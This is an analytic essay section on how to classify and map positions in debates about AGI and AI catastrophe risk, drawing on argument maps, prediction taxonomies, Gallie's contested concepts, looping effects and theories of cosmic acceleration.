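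The website can compare two users and look for their cruxes. In an example from Herrington and colleagues, user A thinks that a world with several dangerous AIs has a 10% chance of catastrophe, and user B says 15%. Accepting B's figure would raise A's total estimated chance of catastrophe by 2.2 percentage points. Since a 5-point change moves A's total by 2.2 points, A must think such a world is 44% likely. Accepting A's figure would lower B's total by 2.4 points, so B must think it is 48% likely. The two users nearly agree about how likely such a world is, and differ more about how dangerous it would be.

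The site also has ready-made worldviews for prominent figures, which an AI estimated from their public statements and the figures have not endorsed. These worldviews are best treated as illustrations, since few people have publicly said whether they expect a dangerous AI to have an internal model of the danger.

Commenters objected that the last two questions hardly matter for the risk, and would have preferred questions about how fast AI will improve, whether present alignment methods will keep working, and whether governments will agree to a ban. One of the mapmakers replied that some parts of a structure shared by everyone will be meaningless to some people and essential to others. The tree can still record a total for any user, but its crux analysis can't identify a user's real reasons if none of the questions cover them.

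*Are we locked into p doom*, by a participant in the same project, describes how an attempt to build an earlier tree became a "convoluted mess" because the group had not agreed on its terms. For example, two people who disagree about whether an AI that is merely indifferent to people counts as misaligned may give different probabilities without disagreeing about what will happen. The participant built a separate tool that starts from the conditions that make the world vulnerable and is used to assess whether AI makes them worse faster than people can correct them. But this tool also depends on contested terms, and under the participant's own definitions, harmful AI such as recommendation algorithms already exists.

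### Classifying the claims themselves

Some authors sort claims by kind without connecting them in a diagram. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) divides predictions about AI into four types.

| Type | What it predicts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline or outcome | When something will happen | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 |
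| Scenario | What follows if certain conditions hold | Human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy will cause mass unemployment |
| Plan | That a certain method will succeed | Scanning a brain and simulating it will produce AI |
| Issue or metastatement | A problem with some or all approaches, or a general fact about the field | Nobody can build AI without a new understanding of epistemology |

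One argument can include several types of position. In Chalmers's argument, premise 1 is a very loose timeline, premises 2 and 3 are scenarios, and the emulation argument relies on a plan. Lucas's objection to it is an issue.

Armstrong and colleagues also list six methods of prediction: causal models, non-causal models such as trend lines, the outside view (treating the case as one of a group of similar cases), philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. They think models generally do better than judgement, but their case studies show that no simple ranking of sources always holds. Dreyfus, an outsider, made more reliable predictions than the scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, even though by all reasonable measures the scientists should have done better.

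The part of the paper most useful for mapping arguments is about finding unstated assumptions. Lucas contrasts humans with formal systems, which can't prove certain true statements about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this assumes a real program on a real machine will behave more like an ideal formal system than like a person. Giving this assumption its own box on the map lets people argue about it directly.

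Another proposed test for models that extend a historical pattern is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the model would still have held. Hanson's pattern of hunting, farming and industry does badly, because a different climate could have delayed farming, and industry might have started earlier in ancient Greece or later in a Europe without much coal. Moore's law does better, though it may depend on a free market, which would then have to be added as another assumption.

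Yampolskiy's 2021 taxonomy covers only objections to the idea that AI is dangerous. It has headings for objections about priorities, technical matters, AI safety work and ethics, along with biased and miscellaneous objections. "AGI is too far away" is an objection about priorities, and "we can always turn it off" is a technical one. The ethical heading covers the view that people should let smarter beings take over, which did not fit any of the three doctrines. The taxonomy would also separate two of McDermott's criticisms. He denied premise 3 but, according to Chalmers, also thought that environmental catastrophe was a more important subject. The second criticism could be right even if every premise is true.

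The heading for biased objections doesn't fit with the others because it concerns why someone makes an objection. An AI developer with money at stake can still give a sound technical reason. Anyone using the scheme to sort arguments should put that reason under another heading and record the conflict of interest separately.

### Whether maps help readers or change minds

The evidence that maps help readers is thin. Horn quotes a graduate student who thought the maps would have saved 500 hours of reading in the first year. This is one person's guess, though an overview could plausibly help a newcomer. Many other students found the maps frustrating because they don't evaluate the arguments, and scholars often asked Horn what the answer was.

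Mapping arguments may help the people who make the map. Herrington and colleagues had not thought much about disasters that a well-meaning AI could cause by mistake. While dividing up the possibilities, they noticed that they had been assuming a dangerous AI would want the disaster, and they came to consider such mistakes significantly more likely. A user who opens the finished tree sees the question already laid out and may not come to the same realization.

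The best reason to doubt that finding cruxes will bring people together is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration. Its participants looked for cruxes, though without using any of these maps, and most of the gap between the two groups remained. Chalmers's symposium is also discouraging, since most of the full sceptics did not discuss his premises in detail even though he had numbered them.

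*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a more hopeful case. For decades, 22 organizations, including environmental groups, oil companies and fishermen, could not agree on what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After analysts introduced a model that made the assumptions, objectives and options explicit, 20 of the organizations supported the same plan, and California passed a law based on it. There was no comparison group, and the account comes from people who recommend this kind of modelling. The organizations also only had to agree on a plan, which people can sometimes do for different reasons. Maya and Tom could likewise support the same AI policy without agreeing about the proportionality thesis.

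## Whether a complex debate can be put in a table

Surveys, lists of camps and argument maps all record people's answers to questions that somebody else chose. Anyone who arranges the answers in a table relies on five premises:

1. Each author has a definite answer to each question.
2. The questions mean the same to everyone.
3. A few dimensions capture what matters.
4. Positions hold still long enough for someone to record them.
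5. Classifying people does not change them.

Each of these is false for some authors. How much that damages a table depends on what the table is for.

### Definite answers

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini state the first premise, that any position on the future of AI must answer three questions, "whether explicitly or assumed". The questions are whether a non-biological intelligence is possible (and whether we could recognize it), over what time frames anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stagnate.

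Many authors leave such questions open. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195*, in November 2026, that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, then added, "We also might not." Neither "yes" nor "no" would be a fair table entry for his view.

Other authors decline to forecast. According to Fisher and Severini, the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimates of AI's effects to the next ten years because he distrusts longer forecasts. If a table has a column for whether AGI will come by 2050, entering "no" for Acemoglu records a prediction he declined to make. Fisher and Severini can reply that his refusal answers their question about time frames, which defends their own scheme but not one that requires dates.

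Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects the question of how probable an AI catastrophe is. It expresses doubt that AI systems are about to act on motives of their own, but predicts that governments and criminals will be able to do terrible damage with them. It describes two common stories about AI agents, one about minds that threaten human existence and the other about overhyped office software, and accepts neither.

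The best reply is to record probabilities where authors give them. Suppose three people divide their expectations among three outcomes.

| | AI transforms the world for the better | AI transforms it for the worse | AI changes little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dina | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Erik | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Farah | 95% | 3% | 2% |

If we label people by the outcome they think most likely, Dina and Farah get the same label and Erik gets a different one. But Dina would have to move only 5 percentage points of probability to agree with Erik, and 55 to agree with Farah. Showing each person's full row of probabilities avoids this misleading grouping.

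Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that probability estimates were very common. They argue that such numbers make speculation look objective and make the people who give them look like experts who can calculate the future. This is a good reason not to invent a number on someone's behalf, but a weaker reason to leave out one that the person has published.

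If an author doesn't answer a question, the table should leave that entry blank, but even occasional blanks can leave many authors with incomplete answers. If authors answer each of four questions 80% of the time, independently, only about 41% (0.8⁴) answer all four. The rest can still appear in the table, but nobody can assign them to a type that depends on all four answers.

### Words that people fight over

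The different definitions of AGI have already caused trouble for the second premise. The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a reason to think such trouble is sometimes permanent. Two people arguing over whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera know what they are arguing about, but if they argue over whether it is a work of art, they may disagree about what counts as art. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gives that name to concepts whose proper use inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper use. His examples include art, democracy and the Christian tradition. He thought no argument could settle these disputes, but that respectable arguments and evidence sustain them, so they need not be mere confusion or a clash of interests.

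Gallie explains the idea with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. Each team has its own style. One relies on speed, while others care more about direction or spin. There are no points, judges or final. The champions are the team that plays best, and each team's supporters say theirs does. The teams are competing for the title and also over what counts as playing best.

To be essentially contested, a concept has to meet four conditions:

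- It is appraisive, meaning that people use it to credit somebody or something with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
- People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders of importance.
- The concept is open, because new circumstances can change what counts as the achievement in ways that nobody can predict.

A fifth condition completes the definition. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and has some appreciation of their criteria.

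"AGI" seems to meet all five. Companies announce it as an achievement. It has many parts, and Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten of them equally, though others would not. Hardly anyone in 2002 could have foreseen an argument about whether a model's harness counts as part of the system. And people who say AGI has arrived know that others deny it.

Gallie himself raised a serious objection, which is that the teams may simply be playing different games, with one word covering several concepts that nobody needs to fight over. His answer is that the contest is real if every team developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of a common exemplar, which all of them accept as showing how to play. For AGI, the obvious exemplar is the human mind. Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning and the ten-part cognitive profile are each based on something human minds do, so their supporters can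 have a real dispute. The $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on is not based on the human mind, so someone who uses it has a different concept and would do better to use a different word.

A common complaint is that Gallie's idea makes any eccentric use of a word as good as any other. The exemplar also helps answer this complaint, because it excludes uses that have no connection to it.

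Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, treat "AI" as both a contested concept and a mobilizing one, which people use both to describe a future and to help bring it about. They borrow the idea of a mobilizing concept from the historian Reinhart Koselleck. On this view, how people define AI affects which policies seem reasonable. Someone who chooses one definition of AGI for a column heading may therefore be taking part in the dispute without meaning to.

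A classifier can avoid much of this by dropping the contested word, as in the earlier question about paid work. Gallie gives this some support in a footnote. He says that when people describe plain facts, several classifications may be equally possible, and it would be absurd to insist on one without some special reason. Disputes start when the description also awards credit. But the plainer question leaves out any credit an author meant to give or withhold by saying "AGI". A second column can record that by listing the features each author treats as essential.

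### What the columns leave out

The four original questions, about AGI's possibility, timing, effect on growth and outcome, concern what people expect. Fisher and Severini think these expectations come from deeper views about history and technological change.

Their clearest case is the argument between Kurzweil and Modis over whether progress as a whole follows an exponential or an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but thinks the next one then takes over with a steeper curve. He has also said that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. Fisher and Severini think both men force very different processes into one pattern. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72%, though he warned that the forecast was only notional. In the United States it has since reached about 92%.

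Fisher and Severini conclude that nobody can answer their three questions by scientific proof. This is true of strict proof, but evidence can still count for or against an answer, as it did against Modis's curve. Their argument is also not a reason to avoid tables, because they replace one set of dimensions with another. Their set leaves out whether AGI would be good or bad.

Assumptions that everybody in a debate shares are a harder problem. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 items on AI and existential risk. They removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, and at least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81. They found that most papers treated growing capability as something that simply happens, and almost none discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, politics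 and who owns the computing infrastructure.

A table made by comparing those 81 papers would probably have no column for any of this, because a column with the same entry in nearly every row looks useless. But a shared assumption can matter more than any difference between the papers, since if it is wrong, every paper that makes it is wrong too.

In their review, Bareis and colleagues report most findings as "many papers" or "almost no contribution", without counts. They covered only papers in English, and they suspect that critical scholars publish in places their databases don't cover. They are openly critical of the literature they reviewed, and conclude that policymakers should not give its scenarios priority. The review isn't enough to support that conclusion. Failing to mention chip supply leaves a gap in an author's argument, but the machines the author worries about may still be built.

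Historical reading can reveal differences that no questionnaire would have included. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studied mainly American writings since the 1960s on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence. Taillandier distinguishes Promethean, spontaneous and scalar posthuman futures, which rest on different liberal ideas about what drives history. These include the unlimited freedom of individuals who remake themselves with technology, the power of markets to organize knowledge, and the rational adding up of everyone's interests over the long term.

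The nine-row table puts two people who both believe that AGI is possible, near, explosive and good in row 1, even if they disagree about whether to control the transition. One who trusts the market would probably resent any attempt to steer it, while one who adds up the interests of future generations might accept strict controls to protect them.

Once a historian has found such a difference, a classifier can add a column for it and check whether it matters. Suppose that 100 people give identical answers to the four original questions, and half of them support an international limit on AI. Their answers don't help us guess which ones do. We then add a question about whether the transition should be steered by individuals and markets or by some authority acting for everyone, and 50 people choose each answer. If 45 of those who chose the authority support the limit, and only 5 of those who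 chose markets do, the new answers let us guess correctly for 90 of the 100. A few dimensions may well be enough for a given purpose, but somebody has to read closely to find out which ones.

### Positions that move

People change their minds, as Yudkowsky did about his 1996 forecast, and the usual remedy is to date every entry. But the categories change too, and dates don't solve that problem, which the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). One of their main examples is the International Classification of Diseases, which experts have revised roughly every ten years since the 1890s. Revisions let doctors record what medicine has learned, but they also make old and new statistics harder to compare. If a revision moves a condition from one heading to another, the deaths recorded under the first heading drop and those under the second rise,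 even if just as many people die of each condition as before.

If a 2026 table of views on AGI uses a more demanding definition than a 2010 table, some authors will appear to have become more sceptical without changing their minds. The best protection is to keep the original wording of each answer so that later readers can reclassify them.

Someone's verdict can change because the world has changed, even if the categories and their beliefs stay the same. For example, a person may support any AI company that promises to stop when its systems become too dangerous. If a company withdraws that promise, the person applies the same rule and becomes a critic of the company. A table that records people's rules will therefore stay accurate longer than one that records their verdicts.

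### Labels that change people

Bowker and Star were mainly interested in how categories affect people. They argue that every category gives weight to one point of view and silences another, and that because this is unavoidable, those who classify are responsible for the results. Their most extreme case is apartheid South Africa, where officials assigned everyone to a racial group that determined where they could live and whom they could marry. Officials sometimes put members of one family in different groups. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the way a person's life is twisted when it conflicts with their official category.

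Classifying opinions on AI has much lower stakes, but a label can still affect whom journalists call, whom governments invite and who gets a grant.

In *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), the philosopher Ian Hacking described how labels can also change the people they describe. Experts name and describe a kind of person. The people described learn about this and react, perhaps by living up to the description or rebelling against it. Eventually the description no longer fits, so the experts revise it and the process starts again. Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. Doctors diagnosed it very rarely before the 1970s and far more often afterwards. As patients and therapists learned what to expect, the typical number of personalities per patient rose from two or three to well over ten. Hacking later contrasted such kinds with quarks, which are unaware of their label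 and so can't react to it.

Looping occurs only if people know about a label and care about it. Chalmers's list of 26 replies probably changed nobody, but "doomer" and "accelerationist" are more likely to change people, since they use these labels to insult others and to identify themselves. Fisher and Severini point to a related loop in forecasts. If enough powerful companies and governments believe that AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it first, which makes AGI more likely.

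Classifying a text, however, does not change it, just as classifying a quark does not change the quark, although the text's author may write the next one differently.

It is an open question whether looping has changed beliefs in this dispute, but an experiment could address it. Researchers could survey a panel's views, tell a random half which camp a published scheme puts them in, and survey everyone again six months later. If the informed half had moved towards or away from the typical views of their camps, the labels would have had an effect.

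### One statement, many reasons

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests the last two premises together. It appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before shares in the AI company Anthropic began trading. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures six days after it appeared.

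Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the first signers included AI safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and accelerationists. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said they "disagree on almost everything". The table compares some of the signers with people who did not sign. Tegmark's reason comes from The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the other reasons come from Dellinger's *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (2026).

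| Who | Signed? | Reason or view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute | yes | Anthropic's leaders warn of uncontrollable AI in public and race towards it in private |
| Guillaume Verdon, founder of effective accelerationism | yes | Anthropic could use regulation to force safety requirements on its rivals |
| Gary Marcus, sceptic about language models | yes | His concerns are not limited to Anthropic |
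| Nathan Lambert, advocate of openly available models | no | Anthropic is seeking power, but the statement is too strong |
| Several AI safety groups, according to Hendrycks | no | They agree, but fear for their relationships or future funding |

Tegmark and Verdon signed for nearly opposite reasons. Tegmark fears that Anthropic will be too reckless, while Verdon fears that it will impose too much caution on everyone else. Both could sign because the statement also accuses Anthropic of self-serving lobbying and of trying to amass power. A researcher who treated the signers as a camp would have a clear rule for who belongs, but membership would reveal little about what anyone expects from AGI. Not signing reveals even less, as Lambert and the silent groups show. The signers share an objection to one company's power, but none of the four original questions is about who should control AI.

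The alliance shows how quickly such groupings can shift. The Center for AI Safety also issued the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed, and three years later it gathered signatures against his company, Anthropic. It may not have changed its view of the danger. According to Constantin, the center complained that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That change could turn a supporter into a critic in the way described above.

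The statement is itself an attempt to change a label. The signers think that Anthropic profits from being called a "safe AI company", which is an appraisive term in Gallie's sense. If the groups that Hendrycks mentions kept quiet to protect their funding, the prospect of appearing on a public list changed their behaviour. That account comes from an organizer with an interest in making support look wider than it was. Even if it is true, this is not a full looping effect, because the groups hid their opinion without changing it. But anyone who classifies people by their public statements would still misclassify these groups.

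### The case for classifying anyway

These difficulties don't count against a table of ideal types, because ideal types need not fit anyone. Fisher and Severini offer three imaginary worlds as reference points. Obstacles to innovation multiply faster than new ideas in the stagnation world, at the same rate in the steady-state world, and more slowly in the singularity world. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep innovation at a constant pace (since 1.055¹³ ≈ 2). That figure marks the border between two of the worlds, so people who expect AI to do most research can say how far past the border they think it will take us.

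A table can also handle mixed cases if membership comes in degrees. A classifier might give the Breakthrough Journal's writers 0.8 for scepticism about machines with motives of their own and 0.6 for concern about misuse. These grades measure how well each description fits rather than how likely it is, so they don't have to add up to 1. However, two readers may find it harder to agree on a grade such as 0.6 than on a simple "yes".

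The strongest argument for careful classification is that without it, people can mistake disagreement for consensus. After the 2023 statement on extinction, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "scientists and experts" had declared AI an existential threat and that governments must listen. Fisher and Severini point out that this presented a deeply divided community as unanimous. Even a rough table with two camps would have described that community more accurately.

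Partisans also group people in their own ways. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece, attributes the November 2026 statement to "doomers" and divides them into Anthropic loyalists and people who want to shut down AI development. Verdon signed the statement and wants AI to advance as fast as possible, so he fits neither group.

Academics can make similar mistakes. Bareis and colleagues credit the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, with helping to bring existential risk from AI to the centre of American policymaking, but Andreessen has dismissed people who fear that risk as naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists. A table would have separated him from those people if it had one column for how much power someone ascribes to AI and another for whether they fear it.

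Critics of classification also produce classifications of their own. Fisher and Severini describe two camps with two variants each, Taillandier describes three futures, and Bareis and colleagues end with a table of questions for detecting hidden assumptions. This suggests that they object to particular tables and to what people infer from them, rather than to classification itself.

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues show how to use a rough scheme responsibly. They sorted 31 texts about AI into four groups: 13 by enthusiasts, 10 by "catastrophists", five by critics and three with several views. They admit that the division "creates artificial boundaries", but it does little harm because they used the labels mainly to describe a varied sample. Their analysis follows themes that run across the groups, such as describing AI as an agent and leaving out the people who build it.

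### What a table has to assume

A table of positions can be a simple index of what certain texts contained on certain dates, in answer to questions chosen for a stated purpose. A more ambitious table is meant to show the real divisions among people and to explain or predict their actions.

| Premise | Modest table | Ambitious table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors have definite answers | Only where there is an entry; blanks and probabilities are fine | Needed for nearly everyone, or types will depend on guesses |
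| Questions mean the same to everyone | Needed within each column | Needed |
| A few dimensions capture what matters | Only for the stated purpose | Needed for whatever drives people's conclusions |
| Positions hold still | Not needed if every entry has a date | Needed for as long as the predictions run |
| Classifying people does not change them | Not needed, because published texts don't react | Needed, or else an estimate of the effect |

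Both kinds of table need questions that mean the same thing to everyone, because entries in a column can't be compared if they answer different questions. A careful author can usually ensure this by replacing terms like "AGI" with descriptions. The other four premises matter much less to an index. A modest table can therefore withstand most of the objections, but it can't support a claim such as "people of this type will oppose regulation".

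The three doctrines of dominance, extinction and replacement are closer to the ambitious kind, since their authors expect them to shape what countries do. Ministers who start to think of their own policies in those terms may move closer to one of the doctrines or take care to avoid it. An accurate classification could then become less accurate because influential people had read it.

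## Unifying knowledge by classification and by abduction

People who want to unite many sciences in one body of knowledge can do so by classification or by abduction. Classification means giving every science or claim a place in one scheme, which can organize a whole dispute without explaining any of it. Abduction means looking for one hypothesis that explains findings across many fields. Some writers on the singularity have taken abduction very far, proposing a single law that covers the history of stars, animals and computers.

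### A place for everything

In 1751 the mathematician Jean d'Alembert introduced the French *Encyclopédie* with a tree of knowledge adapted from Francis Bacon. Its main branches were history, philosophy and the arts, which he matched to memory, reason and imagination. In the 19th century the philosopher Auguste Comte arranged the sciences in a line from mathematics through astronomy, physics, chemistry and biology to sociology. Libraries that use the Dewey Decimal Classification put artificial intelligence at 006.3, ethics at 170 and economics at 330.

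A book arguing that AGI will end poverty could go on any of those three shelves. The librarian has to pick one, but the choice adds nothing to our knowledge of AGI. Comte's linear ordering of the sciences is more informative because he held that each science depends on the ones before it, which could be false. A scheme that only assigns places is hard to refute, but it doesn't predict anything. The nine rows of positions on AGI form such a scheme, since they show where a view belongs without explaining why anyone holds it.

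### From a surprising fact to a hypothesis

Abduction is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) traces the idea to Aristotle's *apagoge*, a form of reasoning whose conclusions are probable. The modern version comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who worked on it from 1865 to 1914, according to *Abductive Inference and C. S. Peirce* (2021).

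In 1878 Peirce illustrated abduction with a bag of white beans. You can deduce that any beans you take from the bag are white, whereas if you find white beans on the table next to it, you can guess that they came from the bag. Peirce later gave this kind of guess a general form: a surprising fact, C, is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true.

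As a deduction this would be invalid, as *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a cleaning lorry may have passed. Computer scientists often write the requirement as

Theory ∧ Hypothesis ⊨ Observation

which means that the background theory and the hypothesis together entail the observation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives debugging and medical diagnosis as everyday uses, and notes that several hypotheses may explain the same observation. Rain and the lorry both satisfy the formula.

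Someone then has to choose between the possible explanations. In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman named this step "inference to the best explanation", and many people now call it "abduction" too. It concludes that a hypothesis is probably true, whereas Peirce concluded only that a hypothesis was worth testing. Omar and AlAhmad (2026), in *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence*, stress that for Peirce a plausible hypothesis was one stage of an inquiry that also needs evidence and criticism.

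### When separate fields agree

In 1840 the scholar William Whewell used the term "consilience of inductions" for an especially strong kind of support for a theory. It occurs when a conclusion drawn from one class of facts coincides with a conclusion drawn from a different class. His main example was Newton's theory of gravity, which explained both how the planets disturb one another's orbits and why the direction of the Earth's axis slowly shifts, though nobody had thought the two were connected.

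Consilience is persuasive when the classes of facts are independent. Suppose a theory starts with odds of 1 to 50, and each class of facts is ten times more probable if the theory is true than if it is false. Two independent classes raise the odds to 100 to 50, a probability of 67%. If the second class repeats the first, the odds rise only to 10 to 50, or 17%.

The biologist E. O. Wilson revived the term in his 1998 book *Consilience*, expanding it from a test of theories into a programme for uniting the sciences and humanities. Electronic Book Review's *Consilience Revisited* quotes his definition, a "jumping together" of knowledge that creates a common groundwork of explanation. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology complained that Wilson is unclear about the term and listed eight phrases in which he uses it, including a consilient world view and a criterion of consilience. *Concerning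 the Unity of Knowledge and the Aim of Scientific Inquiry* objects that Wilson presumes an underlying unity and then tells scientists how to look for it. Whewell's test does not require this presumption, because two lines of evidence can fail to support the same theory.

In papers from 1981 and 1989, the philosopher Philip Kitcher tried to define unification precisely. On his account, scientists explain by using the same few patterns of argument to derive many conclusions. Newton's pattern is to specify the forces on a body, apply the laws of motion and derive the body's path, and it works for planets, tides and cannonballs.

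Counting patterns isn't enough, though. The single pattern "God willed that X, and whatever God wills happens, so X" yields every fact, because anything can replace X. Kitcher excludes such cases by requiring patterns to be stringent, which means they restrict what can go into the blanks.

Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, discuss another reason to value unification, which is that different phenomena may have a common basis. For example, all matter consists of the same few kinds of particle, so we can reasonably expect one theory to cover a lot of it. They add that philosophers dispute many accounts of why unification is good. For a law of cosmic acceleration, the question is whether stars, species and laptops share a basis that explains their growth, or whether their growth only follows the same curve.

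### From the big bang to the laptop

Big History tells the past as one story, starting with the big bang. *What is Big History?*, by David Christian, the historian who named the field, presents it as an attempt at the consilience that Wilson called for. In *The keen longing for unified, all-embracing knowledge*, Christian argues that today's fragmented scholarship is abnormal, since most earlier societies sought a unity of knowledge and often expressed it in origin stories.

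Several themes could hold this story together. In *10^500. The Darwinian Algorithm and a Possible Candidate for a ‘Unifying Theme’*, Baker proposes random variation followed by non-random selection, which he finds in cosmology and geology as well as in biology and culture. Kurzweil proposes the law of accelerating returns. *The law of accelerating returns* summarizes his argument, from essays of 2001 and 2004, that technology builds on itself like any evolutionary process, so change is exponential and the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil concludes that machine intelligence will overtake ours within a few decades and rupture human history.

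In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) prefers a measurable quantity, energy rate density, which is the energy that passes through a system per second per gram. The Sun emits 4 × 10³³ ergs a second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its value is 2 ergs per second per gram. A resting or lightly active person runs on about 130 watts and weighs perhaps 70 kilograms, which gives roughly 20,000.

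| System | Energy rate density (ergs per second per gram) |
| --- | --- |
| The Sun | 2 |
| Recently evolved plants | about 10,000 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| MacBook laptop | 280,000 |
| Human society as a whole | 500,000 |
| Car | 1,000,000 |
| Newest fighter jets | 82,000,000 |

Chaisson treats these values as a measure of complexity, and explicitly not of intelligence. The values rise faster and faster over nearly 14 billion years when plotted against the dates when each kind of system appeared. A later paper, *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015), calls energy rate density a reasonable candidate to help unify the sciences.

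Calling these accounts abduction is an interpretation. Christian writes of consilience, Kurzweil writes of a law, and Chaisson describes his method as observing nature closely and testing conjectures with numbers. But their arguments have the form Peirce gave abduction. It is surprising that the records of astronomy, biology and engineering all seem to show acceleration, and a single underlying process would make it a matter of course.

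### One curve and three conclusions

Eden mentions Kurzweil, Christian and Chaisson together as authors who try to bring acceleration under one law of nature. However, he counts Chaisson, who rejects discontinuity, as an opponent of singularity hypotheses.

Chaisson uses "singularity" to mean a major evolutionary milestone. He thinks a technological singularity in this sense is near, but sees no reason to think it will matter more than earlier ones, such as the origin of stars, the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion and the birth of language. His figures suggest that the energy rate densities of society and of machines may each be slowing, although the two together rise faster than exponentially. He says the data can't show whether machines will overwhelm people, and suggests that they might coexist.

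This conflicts with Eden's definition less than it seems to. Eden's discontinuity is a turning point in human history, and Chaisson allows that the singularity may be central, even threatening, to beings on Earth. A change could be one of dozens over 14 billion years and still be the most important event in human history.

Modis, a physicist, draws yet another conclusion from much the same history. In a reply printed with Chaisson's chapter, he called energy rate density the best attempt at measuring complexity he had seen, but he read the slowing curves as S-curves and expected complexity to grow more slowly soon. Chaisson insists that slower growth would not mean declining complexity. Part of this disagreement is over wording. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) says that complexity is near its peak and will fall, but the bell-shaped curve behind that forecast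 plots how much complexity each milestone *adds*. Total complexity would still rise, which is compatible with Chaisson's view.

Kurzweil expects a rupture, Modis a slowdown and Chaisson another milestone. We can't tell from a rising curve which of them is right, because they disagree about how it will continue and what it means for people. The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished technological prediction, which concerns what people can bring about by taking certain steps, from prophecy, which announces what history will bring. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* argues that singularity forecasts lie on the border between the two. Popper also warned against treating trends as laws, since a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it.

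### Unity without a master law

Otto Neurath, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, wanted the sciences to work together but distrusted any closed system from which everything would follow. He preferred an encyclopedia, which can grow and can contain gaps and even disagreements. He and his colleagues began publishing the *International Encyclopedia of Unified Science* in 1938. Neurath pointed out that predicting the course of a forest fire takes meteorology, botany and the study of human behavior. A forecaster has to combine the three but doesn't need to derive them from one law. Forecasting when AGI will arrive similarly draws on computer science, chip manufacturing, investment and politics.

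The philosopher John Dupré argued in *The Disorder of Things* (1993) and earlier work that there are many correct ways to classify the same things. Botanists long put onions and garlic in the lily family, but a cook can correctly keep garlic apart from lilies because the cook's groups follow real differences in taste. Dupré's view suggests that an astronomer who groups the arrival of AGI with the birth of stars and a historian who groups it with the Industrial Revolution can both be right, though it doesn't make all groupings equally good. Bowker and Star would add that each classification favours somebody's point of view.

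Margaret Morrison's *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000) raises a problem for unifying knowledge by abduction. Morrison argued that unifying and explaining are different achievements, using James Clerk Maxwell's theory as a main example. Maxwell's theory unified light, electricity and magnetism, but the mathematics that made this possible was so general that it left out the mechanism by which electromagnetic waves travel.

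Energy rate density has the same problem. It applies to the Sun and to a laptop because both have mass and use energy, but it doesn't explain how gravity makes a star or why engineers redesigned a laptop. *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* concedes that the role of energy rate density in the evolution of particular lineages remains "broad and general, not specific and detailed".

Computers are a good test, since they matter most to the singularity. Chaisson suggests that rising energy rate density may be the underlying reason for Moore's law. But his own figures give the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s a value of 320,000 and the MacBook 280,000. Over the same period, with the 18-month doubling he cites, the number of transistors on a chip would have grown more than a million times. Whatever drove that growth, his measure barely registers it. Modis had a related complaint, that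 nobody will accept riding a bicycle as ten times more complex than playing the violin. (By Chaisson's figures it is only four times, though this is hardly easier to accept.)

The boundaries between fields also cause difficulty. *Symbolic Orders and the Structure of Universal Internalization* observes that a common language is hardest to achieve where something qualitatively new begins. Physicists and biologists disagree about the origin of life, and biologists and humanists about the origin of humans. A theory of many singularities has to cover these same transitions.

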